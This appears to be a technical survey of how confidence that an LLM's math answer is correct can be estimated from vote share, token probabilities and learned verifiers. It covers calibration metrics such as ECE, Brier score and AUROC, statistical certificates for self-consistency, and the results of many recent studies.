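# Vote share, token probability and learned verifiers as confidence that a math answer is correct

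## What is being estimated and how an estimate is scored

A large language model solves a math problem by writing out a chain of reasoning and then a final answer. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and software picks each token at random according to probabilities the model computes, so two runs on the same problem can produce different answers. Confidence estimation gives an answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance it is correct. A user might hold back answers with a confidence below 0.9, or use more computing time on problems where the confidence is low.

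### Sampling and checking

The policy (the language model that writes the solutions) produces K solutions to the same problem. A program extracts the final answer from each and groups equivalent answers, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as one. It then compares each answer with a reference answer, and a match counts as verified success. The reference exists only for problems with known answers. An estimator has to work without it, and researchers use it afterwards to measure how good the confidence was.

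Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. They drew 64 solutions per problem from a small reasoning model, appended a prompt that made the model put its final answer in a box, and used the algebra library SymPy to check which answers were equal. On problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, about 27% of samples were correct.

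Verified success is slightly different from being right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on answer-checking programs, reports that rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer (their precision is at least 0.99) but recognise only 86 to 93% of right answers on average. Changing only how answers are extracted can move scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Suppose a checker rejects one right answer in ten, and an estimator correctly assigns 90% confidence to each answer in a batch. The checker will pass only 81% of them, so the estimator will look overconfident. Checker errors therefore distort calibration figures for math, mostly by making confidence look too high.

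The confidence itself can come from three kinds of estimator.

Vote share is the fraction of the K solutions that end in the same answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. It requires only repeated sampling, with no training or access to the policy's internals.

Token probability is a confidence estimate computed from the probabilities the policy gave the tokens it wrote. Kim and colleagues, for example, take the geometric mean of the final answer's token probabilities.

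A learned verifier is a second model, or a small classifier, trained on solutions labeled right or wrong to predict correctness. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution. A value model is a learned verifier that estimates the probability that the policy will reach verified success if it continues from a given point.

### Three targets

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both. If ten samples give 47 four times, 53 three times (from forgetting to subtract the 6), 46 twice and 48 once, the program returns 47, the most frequent answer.

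Each solution that ended in 53 is wrong, so the ideal confidence in any one of them is 0, while the ideal confidence in the returned answer, which is right, is 1. Judging from the first ten samples, an eleventh sample from the policy would be right with a probability of about 0.4. A confidence of 0.4 is therefore about right for a new sample, but too high for a solution that ended in 53 and too low for the returned answer.

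Once a solution is written, it is either correct or incorrect, so a probability assigned to it reflects only the estimator's uncertainty. The success probability, which is the chance that a new sample is correct, depends on both the policy and the problem, and can be 0.4 even with perfect information. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from there, and they estimate it by running many continuations and counting how many are correct. Ten samples are too few for a precise estimate, since the standard error at 0.4 is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 0.15. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use 100 samples per question, which reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

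The target also depends on when someone asks for the confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. Before the reasoning there is no solution to judge, so the paper trains the first number against the share of samples on the problem that succeed. It trains the second against the correctness of the one solution the model has given.

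Confusing the targets measurably increases prediction error. Yang and colleagues tried to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, on a 500-problem subset of MATH. One of their forecasts used perfect knowledge of whether a single sampled response was right. For the model Qwen3-8B, its mean squared error grew from 0.054 at k = 1 to 0.154 at k = 64, because one failed sample is weak evidence that all 64 will fail. A simple classifier on the model's internal activations, trained to predict the success rate, had errors of 0.047 at k = 1 and 0.013 at k = 64.

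Kim and colleagues score each estimator twice, once over all 64 candidates per problem and once over the single answer that selection returns. The confidence in that one answer is called the selected-answer confidence. The two sets of answers differ considerably in accuracy. On AIME, about 27% of candidates were correct, while the returned answer was correct on 46 to 51% of problems, depending on the verifier. Taking the highest-scoring candidate also tends to select one whose score is too high, so an estimator that is well calibrated over candidates may not be well calibrated over returned answers.

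### The metrics

Let p be the confidence in an answer, y the outcome (1 for verified success, 0 otherwise), and n the number of answers. Confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence value.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

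ECE = Σ over bins (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it depends only on order:

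AUROC = P(p of correct > p of wrong) + ½ × P(p of correct = p of wrong)

The risk-coverage curve describes an estimator with a cutoff. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a system that may decline to answer as having two properties, the share of cases it accepts and the error rate among those. For a cutoff t:

coverage(t) = answers with p ≥ t / n

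risk(t) = wrong answers with p ≥ t / answers with p ≥ t

Lowering t from 1 to 0 traces the curve. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at fixed coverages of 0.8 and 0.9.

Researchers compute Brier scores against either the outcome of each sample (0 or 1) or the success probability on each problem. If every sample on a problem succeeds with probability 0.4 and the estimate is exactly 0.4, the expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 against the outcomes and 0 against the success probability. Yang and colleagues prove that the two versions always differ by the average of q(1 − q), where q is the success probability on each problem. Kim and colleagues score against outcomes and Park and colleagues against measured success rates, so their Brier scores cannot be compared directly.

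### Same ranking, different probabilities

Imagine 100 returned answers in three groups, and two estimators, A and B, that put the groups in the same order.

| Group | Answers | Correct | Confidence from A | Confidence from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Low | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.825. A's confidence equals the accuracy in every group, so its ECE is 0, while B's is 0.26. The Brier scores are 0.156 for A and 0.267 for B.

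Any decision that depends only on the order of the scores is the same under A and B. Software that must return one of several candidates picks the one with the highest score, and Park and colleagues note that any transformation that preserves the order does not change that choice. A user who can check 60 answers by hand and accepts the other 40 unread will accept the same 40 under A and B, including 4 wrong ones. The two risk-coverage curves are identical, with a risk of 0.10 at coverage 0.4, 0.23 at coverage 0.7 and 0.40 when the user accepts everything.

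A and B give different results when the user applies a fixed threshold. A user who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 accepts 40 answers under A, 4 of them wrong, and 70 under B, 16 of them wrong. The same problem arises when the user can abstain. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Under this rule, the user abstains on the low group with A and finishes with 38 points, but answers everything with B and finishes with 20. The user could find a better cutoff for B by looking at some labelled answers, but that amounts to calibrating B.

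Setting a sampling budget needs the probability too, and here it has to be the success probability of a fresh sample. Park and colleagues give the number of independent samples that yields at least one correct answer with probability C:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99 and a true p of 0.2 this is 21 samples. An inflated estimate of 0.75 gives 4, and four samples contain a correct answer only 59% of the time. (Something must still pick the correct one out.)

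Park and colleagues observed this with a real verifier, an off-the-shelf process reward model (PRM), which they used to set the sampling budget for the small model Llama-3.2-1B on the 500 MATH problems. The PRM's scores were too high, so the rule drew about one sample per problem instead of 64, and accuracy was 0.228, compared with 0.476 with all 64. After they recalibrated the PRM, the rule used 64% of the full budget and accuracy was 0.462. The original PRM ranked the candidates in both runs, so the gain came from the larger budgets that the better probabilities led to.

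### Good scores from empty estimates

An estimator that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy, has an ECE of zero. In the example above, it gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, so they fall into one bin, whose accuracy is also 0.6. Its AUROC is 0.5, because identical scores can't rank right answers above wrong ones.

Because of sampling noise, the constant can even score better than an honest forecast, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows for ECE and the other calibration measures in common use. On another 100 answers with the same three group sizes and success rates, A will typically have an ECE of about 0.05, because the observed accuracy in each of its three bins will differ slightly from the forecast. The constant 0.6 has only one bin, and its ECE will be about 0.03.

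In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers and for a small squared error in its stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values until the average matched its accuracy.

Reporting AUROC alongside ECE exposes a constant estimator, but an estimator can score well on both and still be unable to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored an estimator that reports the question's success probability and ignores the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83. It gives each question's success probability perfectly, but it assigns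 the same number to all ten answers, so it can't help identify which are correct. An AUROC that pools many problems can therefore come largely from telling easy problems from hard ones.

ECE can also mislead on benchmarks where nearly every attempt fails. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.42% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in a single attempt. On these problems, Park and colleagues' recalibration lowered the PRM's ECE from 0.236 to 0.0041, the lowest they report for any model. Predicting zero for every problem would do about as well, because its ECE would equal the average success rate, 0.0042. The recalibrated estimates do seem to have been near zero, since the budget rule assigned all 64 samples to every problem, which at C = 0.99 requires an estimate below about 0.07. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that solves 14% of the same problems, the ECE after recalibration was about seventeen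 times as high, at 0.069, but that model's success is much harder to forecast.

The Brier score shrinks in the same way. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a constant forecast at the base rate r scores r(1 − r). That is 0.24 when 60% of answers are correct, 0.09 at 10%, and 0.004 at Llama's 0.42%. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population. A common remedy is the Brier skill score, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, defines as

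skill = 1 − Brier / Brier of the constant base-rate forecast

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the constant forecast. Estimator A has a skill of 0.35. Estimator B has a skill of −0.11, worse than the constant forecast, even though it ranks the answers exactly as A does. In Kim and colleagues' AIME test, a small classifier on the policy's internal states had a Brier score of 0.081 over all candidates. The constant forecast would have scored 0.199, so the classifier's skill is 0.59, and the base rate explains little of its low Brier score.

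*The problem with the Brier score* objects that the metric can score a forecast of zero better than a sensible small probability when the event is rare. Rescaling does not fix this. If the true success probability is 0.01, a forecast of 0 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score and a forecast of 0.03 adds 0.0004, so zero scores better. For setting a sampling budget, however, 0.03 is the better forecast. The formula gives 459 samples for the true probability and 152 for a forecast of 0.03, but it has no finite answer for a forecast of zero.

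## Vote share: what agreement among samples measures

If N(a) of the policy's K solutions end in the answer a, the confidence in the returned answer is

vote share = largest N(a) / K

Researchers also call this number agreement or self-consistency. In the divisibility example, with four votes out of ten for 47, it is 0.4.

Let p(a) be the probability that a single sample from the policy ends in answer a. By the law of large numbers, N(a)/K, the fraction of the K samples that end in a, approaches p(a) as K grows. The vote share therefore approaches the probability of the policy's most likely answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the same limit to prove that, with unlimited samples, voting never returns the right answer if the policy gives a wrong answer a higher probability.

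The limit depends only on the policy and the prompt, not on the reference answer. If the answer key misprinted 47 as 53, correcting it would make 47 right instead of wrong, but the vote share would stay at 0.4. The limit equals the success probability when the favourite is right. Otherwise, it is the probability that the policy makes one particular mistake, and the success probability could be zero.

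### When a share of 0.6 means a 60% chance

The most common answer to a single problem is either right or wrong, so its vote share can match its chance of being correct only across many problems. Calibration requires that the most common answer is right on 60% of the problems where its share is 0.6. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which deals with votes from annotators, gives a stricter version that also covers the other answers. If 20 four-option questions all have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the answers with those shares should be right on 12, 4, 2 and 2 questions respectively.

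Sampling alone can't show whether a policy meets this condition. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses answer frequency instead of labels as a training target for confidence. It proves that the frequency is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the policy's probability for an answer. Treating that estimate as confidence that the answer is correct requires assuming that the spread of answers reflects the policy's uncertainty about which one is right.

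Agreement among samples may be evidence that a math answer is correct. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesised in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes lead to different answers. Two unrelated mistakes are less likely to produce the same answer when more answers are possible.

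A majority is stronger evidence of correctness when errors are spread over more wrong answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a policy is right on 20% of its samples and its errors are spread evenly over the other 999 values. At least three of five samples will agree on the right answer in 5.8% of sets of five samples, and on the same wrong answer in about 0.0005%, so a majority is almost certainly right. If the policy is also right on 20% of its samples for a question with four options, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, a correct majority still appears in 5.8% of sets, but a wrong one appears in 37%, so a majority is right only 14% of the time.

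In both cases, three votes out of five give a share of 0.6, which is far too low as an estimate of the probability of correctness in one case and far too high in the other. Scattered errors are a good reason to trust agreement, but they don't make the share a calibrated probability. The share is calibrated only if errors coincide at some intermediate rate. Real errors do coincide, since a natural slip such as forgetting to subtract the 6 produces 53 every time.

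### Bias and sampling error

For an answer chosen in advance, N(a)/K is an unbiased estimate of p(a). The winning share is biased upward because the program picks the largest count after seeing the votes. That count is always at least as large as the favourite's, and sometimes larger, so on average the winning share is at least p(favourite).

The bias is largest when the policy is undecided. Suppose it gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and K is 5. The possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, with probabilities 2/32, 10/32 and 20/32, so the expected winning share is

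(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 0.6875

If two answers tie with a vote share of 0.5 each and one of them is right, the winner is right half the time. This tie can't happen when five samples are split between two answers, because one answer always has at least three votes.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, one option must receive at least a quarter of the votes, so the winning share can't fall below 0.25 even if the policy is always wrong. In practice the share stays well above this minimum. A policy that guesses blindly among four options has an expected winning share of 0.50 at K = 5, twice its accuracy. On open-ended problems the minimum is 1/K, so the winner has a share of 0.2 even when five samples give five different answers.

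Random error comes on top of the bias. The standard error of an answer's share is √(p(1 − p)/K):

| K | Expected winning share, two equally likely answers | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

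A 95% margin of error of m requires about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/m² samples. At p = 0.5, a margin of 0.10 requires 97 samples and a margin of 0.05 requires 385. At p = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 requires 139.

These figures assume independent samples. Some systems save computation by branching several solutions from one shared opening, so a bad opening affects them all. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) give the standard correction in *Realized versus Population Reliability*. If the votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ, K samples carry as much information about the average as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 64 samples are equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones, and adding more samples from the same opening cannot raise that above 5.

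### Temperature

Most systems sample with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower T favours the more likely tokens.

Suppose the policy gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. With many samples, the top answer's vote share will be about 0.60 at T = 1, 0.69 at T = 0.5, 0.84 at T = 0.25 and 0.98 at T = 0.1. The vote returns the same answer at each temperature, so its correctness doesn't change.

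At T = 0, the policy always writes its most probable token. This is called greedy decoding. All K solutions are then identical, and the vote share is 1 on every problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with greedy decoding. Forty greedy samples per problem would therefore give a confidence of 1.0, an accuracy of 0.565 and an ECE of 0.435.

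In measured data, too, agreement can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. In a test on forecasting questions rather than mathematics, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that agreement fell from 66% at temperature T = 0.2 to 30% at T = 2.0. The accuracy of single samples stayed at about 37% until T reached about 1.6, then fell to 33% as the model began to produce malformed output. Agreement was far above accuracy at the lowest temperature and slightly below it at the highest. The two averages must have matched at some temperature in between, but only because of the temperature setting.

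Raising the temperature, for example from 0.4 to 1.0, can make the voted answers more accurate while lowering confidence in them. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) finds that as temperature rises, single samples tend to become less accurate but the winner of a large vote tends to become more accurate, often with the best result near T = 1.0.

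A few labelled examples can be enough to choose a temperature that calibrates vote share. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models that interpret the internal activations of other models, again not a math task. It picks the temperature at which average agreement on some labelled cases equals accuracy on those cases. Five labelled cases were enough to bring ECE on the rest close to the lowest value at any temperature. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for one model to 2.0 for another, and accuracy alone did not predict it. A vote share is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature, and a temperature that calibrates one policy may not calibrate another.

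### Other scores from the same votes

Vote share doesn't depend on how the losing votes are divided among the other answers. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, illustrate this with two distributions in which the most common answer has 50% of the votes. In the first, one other answer has 49%. In the second, nine other answers split the remaining half equally. The vote share is 0.50 in both, but the gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first and 0.44 in the second.

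Lyu and colleagues test this gap and a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes spread over the answers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, group samples that share an answer into clusters. They add a score based on the number of clusters and another that compares the winning answer with each rival in turn. The table applies all these scores to the divisibility example, where the answers had 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes.

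| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | winner's votes / K | 0.40 |
| First–second gap | winner's share − runner-up's share | 0.10 |
| Entropy score | 1 − entropy of the shares / log(number of distinct answers) | 0.08 |
| Cluster number | 1 − number of distinct answers / K | 0.60 |
| Pairwise comparison | product over rivals of winner's votes / (winner's votes + rival's votes) | 0.30 |

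The same ten samples give confidences from 0.08 to 0.60, depending on the measure. All five measures are computed from the votes and rise with agreement, but only vote share estimates the probability of a particular event. If one of them is well calibrated on some benchmark, that is a coincidence of the policy, the problems and the temperature.

The entropy score is 0 both for a 5–5 split between two answers and for ten different answers, because it normalizes by the number of distinct answers. Cluster number works poorly on multiple choice, where the options limit how many distinct answers can appear. With 16 samples and four options, it can't fall below 0.75.

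### The early calibration studies

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency. They gave four language models a prompt with worked examples, drew 40 solutions per question, and returned the most common answer. PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They also plotted accuracy against the share of samples that agreed with that answer and found the two "highly correlated" on GSM8K. They suggested that low agreement could serve as a sign of uncertainty. The correlation supports using agreement to rank answers, but they did not measure ECE or the Brier score.

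Wang, Song and colleagues made that measurement in 2024. They drew 16 samples per question from models of the Mistral and LLaMA2 families, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and on 2,985 multiple-choice problems from a benchmark called MathQA. They compared the vote-based scores with two averages of token probabilities and with P(True), for which the policy judges its own answer and the probability it gives to the word "True" becomes the confidence. These are the results for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the largest instruction-tuned model in the Mistral family they tested:

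| Confidence | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K Brier | MathQA ECE | MathQA Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole solution | 0.233 | 0.252 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
| Token probability, answer only | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.281 |
| P(True) | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Vote share | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| Cluster number | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.215 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.174 |

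Vote share is clearly the better confidence measure here, but the alternatives are weak. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Across the four Mistral-family models and both benchmarks, 21 of the 24 Brier scores for token probability and P(True) were worse than that, while all eight for vote share were better. The token probability scores in this study are also untrained averages, which are a crude way to use the policy's likelihoods.

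On ECE alone, P(True) would have looked better than vote share in one case. For the base version of Mixtral on GSM8K, P(True) had an ECE of 0.070 against 0.173 for vote share, but vote share had the better Brier score, 0.156 against 0.201. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute P(True)'s low ECE to its placing most answers in a few bins, since near-constant estimates can score well on ECE. They also found that vote share's Brier score stopped improving after eight samples.

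Lyu and colleagues extended the test to eleven models and nine datasets, four of math word problems and the rest covering planning, family relations and questions that need several facts. They drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.4. Averaged over the datasets and five prompt styles, vote share had a Brier score of 0.151 for OpenAI's Codex, compared with 0.179 for P(True) with examples in the prompt, the best alternative that did not use agreement. For GPT-4, vote share scored 0.119, the first–second gap 0.114, and confidence written out by the model 0.154. For LLaMA-70B, vote share scored 0.154 and token probability 0.252.

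Among the vote-based scores, vote share was best for Codex and most of the open models, while the gap and the entropy score did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo, most of the improvement came from the first three to five samples, and the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

Lyu and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened calibration. The Brier score of vote share rose from 0.183 for Mistral-7B to 0.216 for its instruction-tuned version. Temperature may explain part of this, because they sampled every model at 0.4. Wang, Song and colleagues sampled base models at 0.6 and instruction-tuned models at 1.0, and found that the same two models had similar Brier scores (0.185 and 0.180 on GSM8K, 0.225 and 0.227 on MathQA). The two studies also used different datasets and prompts, so the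 comparison is only suggestive.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well their vote shares are calibrated. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, measured the ECE of vote share at a temperature of 0.4 for two models that solved about 75% of GSM8K in a single attempt. It was 0.081 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.154 for Qwen-turbo, whose vote shares were overconfident. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the figures were 0.044 and 0.196. Voting over 20 samples raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.5 points for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 3.4 for Qwen-turbo, which would fit a tendency for Qwen-turbo to repeat its mistakes.

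Switching to the first–second gap lowered Qwen-turbo's ECE on GSM8K to 0.127 and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's to 0.170. The gap cannot exceed the vote share, so it improves calibration when the share is too high and worsens it when the share is about right. Huang and colleagues' method shows the policy its earlier disagreements before it answers again, and it reduced the ECE of vote share to 0.039 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.102 for Qwen-turbo. This makes the samples dependent, so the share no longer estimates a fixed p(a).

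### Certificates that the winner is the favourite

These studies used mostly elementary math problems and treated agreement as direct evidence of whether the answer was correct. Work since late 2025 separates the claim that the answer with the most votes is the model's most probable answer from the claim that the most probable answer is correct. Statistical tests can settle the first claim using only the votes.

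The difficulty of settling it depends on the gap Δ between the two most probable answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for the favourite to win with probability 1 − δ, and that in the worst case 1/Δ² samples are too few. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give an approximation for their own stopping rule, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and ε is the permitted error rate:

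K ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × log(1/ε)

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and an error rate of 5%, this is about 30 samples. With 0.4 and 0.3, as in the divisibility example, it is about 420, so a 4–3 lead after ten samples is very weak evidence that 47 is the model's most probable answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also found that the gap, scaled by its sampling noise, tended to be smaller on harder problems from MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH. Agreement therefore provides some information about difficulty without using any labels.

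Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, certify an answer chosen in advance, using a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of the current wealth that the next vote will go to answer r and not to its rival a. After N(r) votes for r and N(a) for a, the wealth is

(1 + λ)^N(r) × (1 − λ)^N(a)

If r is no more probable than a, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound holds however often the user checks, so the user may look at the votes after each sample and stop once the wealth is high enough. At an error rate of 5%, CITE requires a wealth of 60. With λ fixed at 0.5, a lead of 14 votes to 2 gives a wealth of about 73, which is enough to pass. A lead of 4 to 3 gives 0.63, less than the gambler started with. The full method mixes several values of λ and also checks that no answer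 not yet sampled could be more probable than r.

CITE certifies that an answer is more probable than each rival. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's rule also compares the leader with all the remaining answers combined, which is a harder test when the errors scatter widely. In a simulation by Ota and colleagues with a long tail of rare answers, CITE certified the most probable answer in 93% of runs within 512 samples, while the older rule almost never did so within 2,048. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies that an answer has more than half of the probability. A separate reward model, which scores solutions, sets the size of the bets, so a poor reward model delays the certificate but can't make it invalid.

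A certificate for one problem also doesn't extend to a set of problems. For each problem, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe took Claude Haiku 4.5's most common answer in a pilot sample and tested it on fresh samples. That answer's average probability was about 0.98 on GSM8K. On AIME the average was about 0.43, less than a majority, even though they could certify a majority on 24% of the problems individually.

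None of these procedures can certify correctness, because the votes are their only evidence about the answer. Suppose one policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, and another policy has the two reversed. The votes look the same in both cases, and the certificate arrives equally fast. More samples make the second case worse. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that if a wrong answer has probability q and the right one a smaller probability p, the chance that a vote over K samples returns the right answer is at most

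e^(−K(√q − √p)²)

For 0.6 and 0.2, this is about 0.1% at K = 64.

Measuring how often the most common answer is wrong requires labelled data. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500. A wrong answer had more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the solutions, and on 27.2% when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that a form of reinforcement learning without labels shifts the model's probability towards the answer that was already most likely, which raises that answer's vote share whether or not it is right.

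## Token probabilities: the model's own likelihood as confidence

Vote share needs many solutions to the same problem, whereas token probabilities give a confidence after a single one.

### The measures

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities the policy gave to the n tokens of a solution, each computed from the problem and the tokens before it. Their product is the probability of the whole solution, which is tiny for any solution of useful length. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the product is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Researchers therefore usually average over the tokens:

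mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

geometric mean probability = exp(mean log-probability)

In this example the geometric mean is 0.9 whatever the solution's length. Perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so ranking solutions by low perplexity or by high mean log-probability gives the same order. Taking the geometric mean over only the tokens of the final answer gives the answer probability that Kim and colleagues used.

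Two other measures use the probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary, including those the policy didn't write. If p(j) is the probability of token j at some position, then at that position

entropy = −Σ p(j) × log p(j)

self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(j))

and the score of a solution is the average over its positions. Low entropy means high confidence. Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures the distance from a uniform distribution, for which it is 0, and it has no upper limit, so it isn't a probability. The table compares the measures for a toy vocabulary of four tokens.

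| Probabilities of the four tokens | Log-probability of the top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.36 | 0.62 | 2.46 |

Self-certainty is highest in the last row, where two tokens both have a substantial probability. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it rises when unlikely tokens become even less likely.

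DeepConf, a method from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), averages the negative log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. It then takes a moving average along the solution and scores the solution by the lowest value, so one uncertain passage is enough to lower the score.

For P(True), in which the policy judges its own answer, the confidence is

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

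All these measures work with a single solution, though P(True) also needs a second, short prompt. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt of about 20 tokens with a one-token reply. All the measures need the policy's token probabilities, which many commercial services hide, but none needs its internal activations. Entropy and self-certainty strictly need the full distribution over the vocabulary. Some services return only the five most likely tokens, which is enough to approximate entropy but not self-certainty.

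### The commitment objection

The main objection to using the answer's probability is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the policy writes it.

In the divisibility example, three of the ten solutions omit the subtraction of 6 and end with a line such as 33 + 20 = 53. After that line, the policy might give 53 a probability of 0.99 as the final answer. A correct solution ends with 53 − 6 = 47, and the policy might then give 47 a probability of 0.99 too. The wrong answer and the right one would have the same confidence. The solutions diverged earlier, when the policy either wrote the subtraction or left it out.

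The total probability of an answer takes every possible chain of reasoning into account:

p(answer | problem) = Σ over chains p(chain | problem) × p(answer | chain, problem)

The probability of the answer tokens is the answer's probability given one chain. Vote share estimates the answer's total probability over all chains, because sampling draws chains in proportion to their probability. In the example, the estimates are 0.4 for 47 and 0.3 for 53. If the answer's probability given the chain is close to 0 or 1 for every chain, almost all the policy's uncertainty about the answer comes from which chain it samples, and the answer's token probability does not measure that uncertainty.

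In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write 64 solutions to each of the 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna measured each solution's margin, the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the best alternative. Among solutions that disagreed with the most common answer, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. This suggests that the reasoning had already determined the answer before the model wrote the letter, since otherwise these margins should have been small. The figure comes from 69 held-out questions, with the test's thresholds fixed in advance, but it covers only one small model and no mathematics benchmark.

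*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme version of the effect in models that answer questions about images. When a model had to reason and answer again with its first attempt still in the conversation, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to almost 1 after one round. According to the paper, the answer doesn't have to appear word for word in the reasoning for this to happen, as long as the reasoning converges on it.

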